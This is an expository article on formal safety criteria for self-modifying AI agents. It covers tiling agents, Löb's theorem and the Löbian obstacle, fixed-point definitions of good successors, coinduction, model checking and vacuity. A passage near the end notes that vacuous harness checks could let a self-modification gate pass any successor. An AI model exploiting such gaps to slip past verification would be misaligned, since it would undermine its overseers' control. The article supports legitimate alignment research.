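# Do formal safety criteria for self-modifying agents cover their successors?

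## What a successor criterion is and how it can fail

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that pursues a goal and can change its own code. It might speed up its search routine, replace the part that forms beliefs about the world, or rewrite the goal. Computer scientists and logicians have studied such agents since the early 2000s, mostly in theory, and much of that work concerns safety. If a program goes through thousands of versions, the properties its designers checked in the first may no longer hold in the last. The usual solution is to let the agent adopt a new version only after establishing that the version meets some formal condition. Whether the agent stays safe then depends on which versions meet that condition.

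That condition is an *acceptance criterion*. A *successor* is any agent that the original turns itself into or builds, whether a rewrite or a separate machine. For a program, the two differ little. Both are source code, and in both cases the original has to decide whether to run code that will then act without it. The only difference is that after self-modification the original is gone. A rule that covered only internal edits would also be easy to get around, because the agent could build an outside device that makes the forbidden edit. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accordingly treats a system created "either anew or via self-modification" as one problem.

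It is less clear where self-modification begins. Readers raised this question in 2013 in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's announcement of a draft paper. One pointed out that any agent that learns is constantly changing itself, and another added that even a calculator changes its state. A third proposed distinguishing a calculator's memory, which changes, from its rules for acting on that memory, which do not. But a machine with fixed rules can emulate one whose rules change, so the distinction is hard to formalize. The criteria discussed here avoid the question by taking a proposed piece of code as given and specifying whether the agent may run it.

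### Why a criterion and not a forecast

An agent cannot vet a more capable successor by working out exactly what it will do. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, you could play at least as well as it does by copying those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, uses this example to argue that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about agents that build agents, arguing that if the parent could check what its successor would do in all scenarios, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent.

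Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the *Vingean principle*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a passage reprinted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge writes that he tried to extrapolate technology in a straight line and found himself "precipitated over an abyss" when he got to minds greater than his own.

The agent can still reason from the successor's design. Deep Blue's programmers did not know what moves it would make against Kasparov, but they had good grounds for believing it would play to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* uses its title phrase for this kind of reasoning about a mind whose outputs you cannot predict, especially one similar to your own. Formal work turns this principle into a restriction on what the agent may prove. The agent may prove that every action the successor takes is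 safe, perhaps by checking that the successor's motors run only after a valid proof of safety, but it may not rely on a prediction that the successor will take a specific action, such as action 17.

One reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person with enough paper could run Deep Blue's computations by hand and so predict every move. This is correct, because the principle depends on limits of time and memory, and a parent without those limits could execute its successor. The objection matters little for real systems, where the limits are severe. But an idealised model with unlimited computing power has to include the principle as an explicit rule, because it doesn't follow from the rest of the model.

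In the 2013 announcement, Yudkowsky argues for proof over other ways of reasoning from the design, such as statistics, because errors accumulate. Suppose that testing lets a catastrophic rewrite through one time in a thousand, and that these errors are independent. The chance of making a thousand rewrites without a catastrophe is then 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Proofs don't accumulate errors in this way, because if the axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, the thousandth theorem is as reliable as the first. The argument is strongest for early rewrites inside a computer chip, where events are close to deterministic and finding true axioms is feasible.

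In the abstract of a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares grant that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defend proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. A commenter on the 2013 announcement objected that one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that tunes its own weights, and that with so many candidate models, work on any single one has only a tiny chance of proving relevant. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy. He argued that knowing how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is not enough to build Deep Blue, but that someone who cannot explain even that is confused about the game. This is a decent reason to begin with the idealised case, but it doesn't assure us that results carry over to real systems, and Yudkowsky himself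 wrote that he could not be certain the analogy holds.

### From the Gödel machine to tiling agents

The idea of an agent that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite is worthwhile goes back to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for computing time. It generates candidate rewrites paired with attempted proofs until it finds a proof that running a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then runs that rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also establishes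 that waiting would yield less utility. Schmidhuber concludes that such a rewrite is globally optimal, relative to what the axioms can prove.

In a draft released in June 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied when agents can approve their successors. They said a design *tiles* if agents built to it approve successors built to it, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They encountered a problem they called the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent that reasons in some formal system cannot approve a successor on the grounds that the successor also relies on proofs in that system. Work on the question continues. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski gives two reasons to study it. Powerful AI systems may gain access to their own code or neural weights, and the research is a sensible precaution even for people who think they have ruled that out.

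### Wrongful admission and wrongful refusal

*Coverage* is the match between the set of successors that an agent's designers would be content to see it create and the set that the acceptance criterion admits. It can fail in either direction. A *wrongful admission* occurs when the criterion admits a successor that the designers meant to exclude, and a *wrongful refusal* occurs when it rejects one that they would have accepted.

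A successor criterion has to be judged on both its wrongful admissions and its wrongful refusals. After a wrongful admission, the wrong agent is running and decides which successors come next, whereas a refusal leaves everything as it was. But a criterion that refuses every successor makes no wrongful admissions and is still useless to anyone who wants a self-improving agent.

Any rule based on proof will wrongly refuse some improvements. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his machine must ignore improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take more time and space than it has. There are environments and utility functions for which it never proves any rewrite useful. This did not bother him, because he argues that where no proof of a rewrite's value exists, "humans cannot do much either".

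The same attitude appears in *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, an online exchange about MIRI's research. One participant proposed requiring a proof of safety for every modification. He conceded that this rules out changes that are safe but not provably safe, but did not find that very restrictive. Another participant replied that MIRI's work began with exactly this strategy, and that MIRI's objection to it was not the loss of some unprovable changes. Which successors a criterion rules out matters more than the fact that it rules some out. The loss is small if it excludes only a few exotic programs that nobody would propose, but a criterion that excludes an exact copy of the agent, or the agent with one bug fixed, has failed at its purpose.

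A successor can behave flawlessly and still be a bad one to accept, because its own criterion is lax and lets in something harmful a generation later. So a criterion has to cover not only what the proposed successor does, but also which agents it would accept and which agents those would accept in turn.

### The chocolate problem

A toy problem from June 2017 contains this difficulty and very little else. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a computer program X faces one of two questions:

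- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

X is a *winner* if it answers yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on without end. Any other program is a *loser*. Chocolate stands for whatever good behaviour the designers care about, and the successors they want are exactly the winners.

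It helps to count how far away the trouble is. A program loses in one step if it answers no to chocolate. It loses in two steps if it accepts a program that answers no, in three if it accepts a program that accepts such a program, and so on. These are generations, and have nothing to do with how long the programs take to run. A few examples, all of which answer yes to chocolate themselves:

| What the program accepts | Winner or loser |
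|---|---|
| Nothing | Winner |
| Only programs with exactly its own source code | Winner |
| Every program | Loser, in two steps |
| Only the program in the row above | Loser, in three steps |

The two winners still have poor coverage. The first refuses every other winner. The second accepts its exact copy but refuses a copy with one variable renamed, so it is too sensitive to implementation details, according to the post. The program that accepts everything never wrongly refuses a winner, but it also accepts every loser. The challenge in the post is to write a winner more general than the first two that accepts itself, modified versions of itself and a broad range of other winners.

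X cannot verify Y by simulation, however long it runs. It could run Y on the chocolate question and see the answer, but Y might receive any of infinitely many programs as a proposed successor, and X cannot test them all. X therefore needs a general argument about how Y decides.

To supply such arguments, the post gives X a *provability oracle* for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. The oracle is an imaginary device that X can use to check whether PA proves any given sentence of arithmetic. No real computer could contain one, because no program can always determine that a proof does not exist. The assumption sets aside logical uncertainty, the uncertainty of a reasoner that has not had time to work out what follows from what it knows. The problem is still used in this form, and *Working through a small tiling result* returned to it in May 2025 for its simplicity.

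### What a theory can prove about itself

A *formal theory* consists of an exact language, a set of sentences in that language called axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences. PA's axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a computer can check it.

PA is a theory of numbers, but numbers can encode sentences, proofs and programs. Once each of these has a number, "program Y answers yes to chocolate" and "there is a proof of P in PA" become claims about numbers. For a theory T that contains PA, □P stands for the sentence "T proves P". With this encoding, T can prove statements about proofs, and an agent that reasons in T can reach conclusions about them.

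A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound, because it can prove something false without contradicting itself.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that a sentence can be true but unprovable in a given theory. In a theory like PA, one can write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA does not prove that sentence, yet from outside the theory one can see that it is true. This makes Schmidhuber's remark about humans somewhat less reassuring, because people who reason from outside a machine's axioms may have good grounds for a claim that can't be proved from those axioms.

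Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory T that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. If T is consistent, it does not prove the sentence "T is consistent". Adding that sentence to T as an axiom gives a new theory which, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency either.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. *Löb's theorem* holds for any such T and any sentence P:

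> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The sentence □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". It looks true for every P to anyone who considers T sound, but by Löb's theorem, T proves it only for those P that T already proves. For example, if PA is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1, so it does not prove "if PA proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. That sentence is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's.

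The proof assumes that T proves □P → P and uses three facts about □: if T proves A, then T proves □A; T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B); and T proves □A → □□A.

1. By Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → P).
2. From L → (□L → P) and the first two facts, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. The third fact supplies □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □P.
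4. With the assumption □P → P, it follows that T proves □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L as well. Combined with step 4, this gives a proof of P.

Gödel had studied the sentence that expresses its own unprovability. In June 1952, in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, whether a sentence H that is equivalent to "H is provable" is itself provable. Unlike Gödel's sentence, H seems to give no way to decide, since it could be true and provable or false and unprovable without contradiction. Löb's theorem, which came out of this question, shows that H is provable. T proves H ↔ □H by construction, so T proves □H → H, and therefore T proves H. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, trace how the early responses by Georg Kreisel and Löb led to provability logic, the study of how □ behaves.

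## What a recursive definition of a good agent admits

The natural definition of a good agent is circular in much the same way as Henkin's sentence. *Working through a small tiling result* gives a version of it, which amounts to this:

> X is good if and only if X accepts chocolate and every successor X accepts is good.

The word "good" appears on both sides of the definition. For a program that answers yes to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself, the definition reduces to "it is good if and only if it is good", which holds whether or not the program counts as good. The definition therefore has more than one solution, and the solutions differ on whether programs with endless lines of successors are good, such as a self-improving agent that can always accept another version.

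### Two solutions for four programs

Suppose that only four programs exist:

| Program | Answer to chocolate | Successors it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Loner | Yes | None |
| Copier | Yes | Only exact copies of itself |
| Refuser | No | None |
| Sponsor | Yes | Only Refuser |

For any set S of programs, let F(S) be the set of programs that answer yes to chocolate and accept only successors in S. This is the right-hand side of the definition, with S in place of the set of good programs. S satisfies the definition, and so could be the set of good programs, if F(S) = S. Such a set is called a *fixed point* of F.

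Loner belongs to every fixed point, because it answers yes and has no successors. Refuser belongs to none, so Sponsor, which accepts Refuser, belongs to none either. Copier accepts only itself, so it belongs to some fixed points and not others. The set {Loner} is a fixed point, since Copier is outside the set and is therefore excluded for accepting itself. The set {Loner, Copier} is also a fixed point, since the only program Copier accepts is now in the set.

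Here {Loner} is the *least fixed point* and {Loner, Copier} is the *greatest*. With four programs, you can find both by inspection. In general, you can apply F repeatedly until the set stops changing, starting from the empty set to get the least fixed point or from the set of all programs to get the greatest. *The mu-calculus and model-checking*, by Bradfield and Walukiewicz, describes this procedure for graphs of machine states.

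| Round | Starting from no programs | Starting from all programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | Loner, Copier, Refuser, Sponsor |
| 1 | Loner | Loner, Copier, Sponsor |
| 2 | Loner | Loner, Copier |
| 3 | Loner | Loner, Copier |

In the right-hand column, a program drops out in the round that matches the number of steps in which it loses, as *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* counts them. Refuser loses in one step and drops out in round 1, and Sponsor loses in two and drops out in round 2. Copier never loses, so it never drops out. But it never enters in the middle column either, because it would already have to be there to enter.

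Both fixed points exist because F is *monotone*, which means that adding programs to S never removes any from F(S). Some recursive definitions lack this property. The course slides *Modal logic for concurrent processes* require the defined term to occur positively, which rules out a definition like "X is good if and only if X accepts no good successor". Under that definition, Copier would be good if and only if it were not good, so no set of programs satisfies the definition.

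The definition has infinitely many solutions outside the toy world. Adding a comment to Copier's source code gives a new program that accepts only copies of the new code, and you can count each such program as good or not independently of the others. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* pointed this out and inferred that an agent would trust its own copy but usually not a variant built on a different solution. He withdrew the objection for that post's version of the definition, where the recursion passes through a proof predicate and Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. The objection still applies to the plain definition, and a designer has to choose a solution.

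### The greatest fixed point and finite chains

The greatest fixed point is the set of winners. A program is a winner if every program in every finite chain of accepted successors starting from it answers yes to chocolate.

1. *The set of winners is a fixed point.* If X is a winner, X answers yes, since X alone is a chain. Take any Y that X accepts. Putting X in front of a chain from Y gives a chain from X, so everything in it answers yes, and Y is a winner too. Conversely, if X answers yes and accepts only winners, any chain from X is either X alone or X followed by a chain from a winner, so X is a winner.
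2. *No fixed point contains a loser.* Let S be a fixed point and take a chain that starts with some X in S. Since X is in S, it answers yes and the next program in the chain is in S. The same holds for that program, and so on to the end of the chain. Every program in the chain answers yes, so X is a winner.

*Working through a small tiling result* replaces the recursive definition with the condition on finite chains and treats the two as equivalent. They are equivalent only if "good" means the greatest fixed point of the recursive definition. Under the least fixed point, Copier is not good, even though every program in every chain from Copier answers yes.

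The least fixed point contains the winners whose lines of successors all end. Suppose a winner is outside it. Since the winner answers yes, it must accept some successor that is also outside. That successor is a winner too, so it accepts another one outside, and the line never ends. The least fixed point therefore excludes every program in an endless line of successors, including any program that accepts itself. An agent limited to a thousand rewrites could qualify, but one that can always accept another improvement could not.

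For chocolate, then, the greatest fixed point is the right choice. The least fixed point wrongly excludes every tiling design by definition, regardless of what an agent can prove.

### Without the chocolate clause

Without the requirement about chocolate, the definition becomes "X is good if and only if every successor X accepts is good." Starting from all four programs, the procedure stops at once, because every successor a program accepts is already one of the four. The same is true of any collection of programs, however large, so the greatest fixed point contains every program in the collection.

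Taking the least fixed point does not solve the problem. The construction starts from the empty set and adds Loner and Refuser in round 1, because they accept no successors, and Sponsor in round 2, because it accepts only Refuser. The result includes Refuser, which refuses chocolate, and Sponsor, which accepts Refuser, but it excludes Copier, which does nothing wrong.

A design can tile whatever else its agents do, because the tiling condition concerns only which successors they approve. A program that answers no to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself tiles as well as Copier does. Similarly, if "accepts chocolate" is replaced with "refuses chocolate" in the recursive definition, every argument above still holds for a line of refusers. An agent could keep its criterion through a thousand rewrites whether that criterion was good or bad at the start, so its ability to preserve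 the criterion is no evidence that it is safe. That ability is worth having only if there are separate grounds for thinking that the first agent's goal is the right one.

### A button that someone has to press

That every program in the line accepts chocolate is a *safety property*: something bad, here a refusal, never happens. A *liveness property* requires that something good happens eventually. Suppose the designers want someone to press a button, and do not mind whether the first agent does it or a later one. The definition that corresponds to the one for chocolate is:

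> X is good if and only if X presses the button or hands over to a good successor.

This example has four agents, each of which hands over to at most one successor. Presser presses the button. Delegator hands over to Presser. Postponer hands over to an exact copy of itself without pressing the button. Idler does nothing and has no successor.

If the procedure starts from the empty set, Presser enters in round 1 and Delegator in round 2, and then nothing changes. If it starts from all four agents, Idler drops out in round 1, and the procedure stops with Presser, Delegator and Postponer. The greatest fixed point therefore includes Postponer, even though its line never presses the button. Postponer counts as good if its copy does, so no round removes it. An agent that relies on its successors in this way puts the task off forever, which is the procrastination paradox. The least fixed point excludes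 Postponer because an agent enters it only if its line presses the button within some definite number of handovers.

Safety and liveness need opposite readings because different kinds of evidence settle them. If a line of successors violates the chocolate requirement, a finite chain ending in a refusal shows the violation, so it makes sense to admit every program for which no such chain exists. But no finite stretch of waiting shows that a line will never press the button, since the next agent might press it. A criterion for liveness therefore has to admit only agents for which there is finite evidence of success.

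Some goals need both kinds of fixed point. If the designers want agents in the line to press the button infinitely often, they need a least fixed point inside a greatest one. The inner condition requires that the next press comes after finitely many handovers, and the outer one requires that this remains true after each press. Bradfield and Walukiewicz show that the order matters. With the greatest fixed point inside the least, the formula describes a line in which every agent presses the button from some generation on. A designer who reversed the nesting would accept a different set of successors, even though the formula would look almost the same.

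### Proof without a base case

Computer scientists developed methods for computing and testing fixed points to verify circuits and software. The verification papers discussed here do not deal with agents that choose their successors. Reading "moves to the next state" as "accepts as its successor" extends their results to such agents, and all the applications below to chocolate and the button also go beyond what the papers cover.

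One of these methods is *coinduction*. The greatest fixed point of F is the union of all sets S that satisfy S ⊆ F(S), so to show that X is in it, we only need to find one such set that contains X. For Copier, let S contain Copier alone. Copier answers yes to chocolate and accepts only Copier, which is in S, so S ⊆ F(S). This proves that Copier is in the greatest fixed point, even though its line of successors is infinite.

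The same method covers more useful programs, such as one that answers yes and accepts any program whose source code matches its own except for variable names. Let S be the set of all renamings of this program. Every member of S answers yes and accepts only members of S, so all of them are winners. Unlike Copier, this program accepts a copy with one variable renamed, but it still refuses a copy with a faster search routine.

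Kozen and Silva (2012), in *Practical Coinduction*, concede that such arguments look like induction without a basis. Ordinary induction starts from a base case and works up. In coinduction, they explain, the property holds unless something prevents it, and any such obstacle would show up when you tried to carry out the step. Copier would have to refuse chocolate or accept a successor outside S, and the step checks for both.

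Kozen and Silva's first example is the dictionary order on infinite sequences of letters. A sequence σ comes no later than τ if its first letter comes no later than the first letter of τ and, when these letters are equal, the rest of σ comes no later than the rest of τ. To prove that σ ≤ ρ ≤ τ implies σ ≤ τ, they compare the first letters and, if these are equal, assume the result for the remaining sequences. This assumption seems illegitimate because the sequences never get shorter, but Kozen and Silva also give the proof in ordinary form. If σ ≤ τ were false, it would fail at some definite position, and you could argue by induction on that position. In the chocolate problem, you can argue the same way by induction on the number of steps a program takes to lose.

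They require the proof to make progress before it uses the assumption, for example by comparing one pair of letters, and not to analyse the rest of the sequence after that. Without the progress requirement, you could prove X good by assuming that X is good. They also warn that coinduction works only for properties defined as greatest fixed points. Postponer shows how it fails for other properties. Let S contain only Postponer. Postponer hands over to a member of S, so the coinductive step succeeds, but nobody ever presses the button. The step proves only that Postponer is in the greatest fixed point, which is the wrong set for a liveness goal.

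### Checking a finite list of successors

If there are finitely many candidate programs and the designers know which ones each would accept, a computer can do the work. *Model checking* is the automatic comparison of a finite system with a formal requirement. The system here is a graph with a point for each program, an arrow from X to Y if X accepts Y, and a label on each program that answers yes to chocolate. Bradfield and Walukiewicz use the *mu-calculus*, a logic with operators for least and greatest fixed points, to write requirements on such graphs. Their formula for "everywhere always p" is

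νX. p ∧ [a]X

where ν stands for the greatest fixed point and [a]X means that every arrow leads into the set X. If p stands for "answers yes to chocolate", this is the recursive definition of a good agent. Its negation, "eventually somewhere not p", is a least fixed point, so the losers are the least solution of their own definition. A computer can find them by starting from the programs that refuse chocolate and following the arrows backwards.

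On a finite graph the rounds must stop, because each round before the last removes at least one program. Cleaveland and Steffen's *A Linear-Time Model-Checking Algorithm for the Alternation-Free Modal Mu-Calculus* gives a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the graph times the size of the formula. It covers formulas in which least and greatest fixed points do not depend on each other, such as the ones for chocolate and a single press of the button. If a program fails, model checkers can also supply a counterexample, here a chain of successors that ends in a refusal.

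The graph is hard to obtain. The chocolate problem puts no limit on the proposals, and no procedure can determine in every case which ones a given program accepts. Model checking suits an agent that chooses among a fixed menu of configurations, but even then a configuration might accept something that is not on the menu. A cautious designer could add one point to the graph to represent all unknown programs and mark it as refusing chocolate. Anything that accepts an unknown program then counts as a loser. This avoids wrongful admissions, provided the graph is accurate, but it wrongly rejects configurations whose unlisted successors are harmless.

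### Requirements that pass for the wrong reason

A model checker can show why it rejects a system, but most tools give no explanation when they accept one. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi argue in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that a positive answer can also hide an error. For example, a system in which nobody ever makes a request satisfies the requirement that the system eventually grants every request, but only because there are no requests to grant. This is called *vacuity*.

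In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi call a property vacuous if it could be made stronger and still hold. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient test for a restricted class of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi with extending the test to more expressive ones. In the simplest case, where a part of the property occurs only once, the test replaces that part with something harder to satisfy, such as a statement that is always false, and checks the system again. If the system still passes, that part made no difference to the result.

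If we replace "is good" in the clause "every successor X accepts is good" with a condition that no program meets, Loner still passes because it accepts no successors, whereas Copier fails. Loner is a winner, so its pass is not a mistake, but the pass gives no information about how Loner judges successors.

A requirement can also be vacuous whatever system it applies to, and *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls such requirements inherently vacuous. Its simplest example of an irrelevant part involves a vehicle that must, within ten seconds, either exceed a speed of 100 or reach a moment from which it exceeds 80 within another ten. The part about 100 has no effect, since any vehicle that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80. A successor criterion could have the same flaw. Suppose a designer writes that X must accept only good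 successors, and must also either answer yes to chocolate or accept only good successors. The part about chocolate has no effect, since any program that meets the first condition also meets the second. On the greatest reading, this criterion admits every program.

Replacing parts of a requirement cannot reveal a missing part, but changing the system can help. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* describes a test that model-checking researchers call coverage. Their use of the term is narrower than the match between intended and admitted successors. A state is covered if changing its label makes the requirement fail. If a request comes before two grants, for example, neither grant is covered, because removing either one leaves the other. In the chocolate problem, the test changes Copier's answer from yes to no and checks it again. Copier then fails the full definition. Without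 the chocolate clause, Copier still passes, and so does every other program after the same change, which is a clear sign that the criterion ignores chocolate.

These tests need a formal requirement and a model to run it on. *Bounded Loops* (2026) examines agent harnesses, the software that surrounds an AI agent and checks its work, mostly with hand-written commands and test suites. According to the paper, no automatic test for vacuity exists for these checks, so vacuous ones keep recurring unnoticed. A gate for self-modification could easily have this defect. If its test suite never shows the new version a proposed successor, the gate will pass that version regardless of the version's acceptance criterion.

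### Circular proofs and what makes them sound

Engineers often prove a large system correct one part at a time, and the parts may depend on each other. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, they prove that part A works assuming part B does, and that B works assuming A does. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note that such mutual dependence is a known source of unsound conclusions. Whether it makes a proof unsound depends on the property being proved.

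Suppose two programs each hold a variable that starts at 0, and at every step each copies the other's variable. The safety claim that both variables always stay at 0 follows by induction over time, because if both were 0 up to the previous step, both are 0 now. The liveness claim is that both variables eventually reach 1. If either variable ever reaches 1, the other program copies it, so the claim about each variable follows from the claim about the other. But both claims are false, because the variables stay at 0.

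For safety, the argument works because some part would have to fail first. Abadi and Lamport had earlier written such specifications as "if the environment meets its assumption, the system meets its guarantee". A system could satisfy that by breaking its guarantee first, as long as the environment broke its assumption later. In *Conjoining Specifications*, they instead require the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. If every part meets this requirement, no part can be the first to fail.

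In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), McMillan observed that earlier circular methods covered only safety properties, and offered a rule that also covers liveness. When you prove Q at time t, you may assume P only up to time t − 1, unless P comes before Q in a fixed order with no infinite descent. Every cycle of claims that rely on one another then contains at least one delay. Rushby checked by computer that the rule is sound in *Formal Verification of McMillan’s Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (2001).

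McMillan tried it on a processor design that executes instructions out of order. An instruction finishes only if its inputs arrive, and its inputs arrive only if other instructions finish. This circularity is harmless because the instruction that produces an input always enters the machine at least one time unit before the one that uses it. A model checker completed the proof in 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II. However, Maier (2003) proved in *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete* that a sound rule of this kind cannot derive every true conclusion.

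McMillan's delay does not carry over directly to the button. In the processor, each instruction depends on earlier ones, and this chain of dependence must end because time has a beginning. An agent that relies on its successors to press the button depends on later agents, and there may be no last one. Requiring a delay between agents doesn't help, because Postponer's line already has a delay at every handover.

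The line needs a *well-founded measure*, a quantity that goes down at each handover and can't go down forever. The simplest is a countdown. Each agent has a whole number, accepts only a successor with a smaller number, and presses the button itself if its number is 0. An agent at 5, for example, either presses the button or hands over to an agent at 4 or lower, so by induction some agent in the line presses it.

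The first agent can accept any successor that has a countdown, however long, without committing to a number itself, because whichever successor arrives will have a definite number. If every possible successor has to be good and their countdowns have no upper limit, the first agent may enter the least fixed point only after infinitely many rounds. Bradfield and Walukiewicz allow for this in graphs where a point has infinitely many arrows.

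In principle, requiring a measure doesn't exclude any line that would press the button, since the round in which an agent enters the least fixed point can always serve as its measure. But the parent has to know that the measure goes down, and a successor that would press the button may not guarantee this. Requiring the measure to go down also rules out exact copies until an agent has pressed the button, because a copy has the same number in its source code. One way around this is to use the clock instead of a number in the source code. An agent that will press the button at noon on a fixed date can hand over to exact copies until then, provided each handover takes at least some minimum time.

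## Why a proof-based criterion refuses the agent's own copy

The set of winners has a clear definition, but an agent still needs a way to tell whether a proposed program belongs to it. Coinduction settles the matter for particular programs, and PA can express arguments of that kind. So a natural criterion is to ask for a proof in PA, whatever form the proof takes. One of the programs in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* does this. Call it Prover. It follows two rules:

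- Always answer yes to chocolate.
- Accept Y if and only if PA proves that Y is a winner.

If PA is sound, Prover accepts only winners, and since it also answers yes to chocolate, it is a winner itself.

Prover also accepts far more programs than Copier does. PA proves that Loner, Copier, and the program that accepts all renamed versions of itself are winners, so Prover accepts all three. But it refuses an exact copy of itself.

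### The derivation

Let W(Y) stand for "Y is a winner", and suppose that Prover accepts its own copy.

1. Prover accepts nothing without a proof, so PA proves W(Prover).
2. By definition, a winner accepts only winners. PA therefore proves, for every Y, that if Prover accepts Y, then W(Y).
3. PA can also prove what Prover's source code does, namely that Prover accepts Y if and only if □W(Y). Combined with step 2, PA proves □W(Y) → W(Y) for every Y.
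4. In particular, PA proves □W(Refuser) → W(Refuser).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves W(Refuser).
6. But Refuser answers no to chocolate, and PA proves this by following the program's steps. PA thus proves both W(Refuser) and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

So if PA is consistent, Prover refuses its copy. *Working through a small tiling result* gives essentially this argument. The problem first arises in step 3, where PA has to prove that whatever it proves about successors is true.

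Since PA proves that Refuser is a loser, the sentence in step 4 is equivalent to "PA does not prove that Refuser is a winner". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so this sentence implies that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the sentence either. Prover therefore cannot approve its copy, because it would need a proof that the copy will never accept Refuser, which is true but not provable in PA.

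PA proves □W(Y) → W(Y) exactly when it proves W(Y), so the missing proofs concern only programs that Prover will never accept.

The problem remains if Prover checks that Y answers yes to chocolate before looking for a proof. Refuser then no longer works in step 4, but Sponsor does, because Sponsor answers yes and PA proves that it is a loser. A check that also covers the programs Y accepts would rule out Sponsor, but not a program that accepts only Sponsor. Changing other parts of the code does not help either. Prover refuses a version of itself with a faster proof search for the same reason it refuses an exact copy.

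*Working through a small tiling result* tentatively attributes the refusal to proof length, because a single proof of fixed length has to cover future proofs of any length. This explanation has some merit. PA can prove that no proof shorter than a million symbols shows Refuser to be a winner, by checking every candidate. But a proof by exhaustive checking is far longer than the proofs it covers, so a parent that relied on it would need much longer proofs than it allowed its successor.

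In other settings, Löb's theorem helps agents trust each other. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Barász and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P. Here a proof of P causes P to be true, whereas a proof that Refuser is a winner would not change Refuser's answer to chocolate. Prover can therefore get □W(Refuser) → W(Refuser) only by trusting PA.

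### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 for agents with an arbitrary goal. Their agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action either achieves the goal or has no effect that matters. Its available actions include building another agent.

Suppose the agent wants to build a successor of the same design. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will act only on a proof that its action is acceptable. It then has to conclude that the action is acceptable. If both agents reason in T, this means inferring P from □P. Under the Vingean principle, the parent doesn't know which actions the successor will take, so it needs this inference for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T doesn't provide it, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

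In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver notes that accepting another agent's judgement that a particular action is permissible is easier than affirming in advance every such judgement it might make. Self-modification requires the harder of the two. Weaver points out that the agent cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the modification, so the difficulty arises even if the successor reasons no better than its parent.

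*escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that the problem goes away if agents can have beliefs about their logic from outside it. On this view, an agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, and the same belief should make it trust anyone else's proofs in that logic. This fairly describes how people treat proofs, but it doesn't help Prover, because Prover's rule depends on what PA proves, and believing that PA is sound adds no theorems to it. If the designers add the soundness of PA as an axiom, the same problem returns for the new theory. If they add an axiom asserting the soundness of the whole new theory, including that axiom, the theory is inconsistent.

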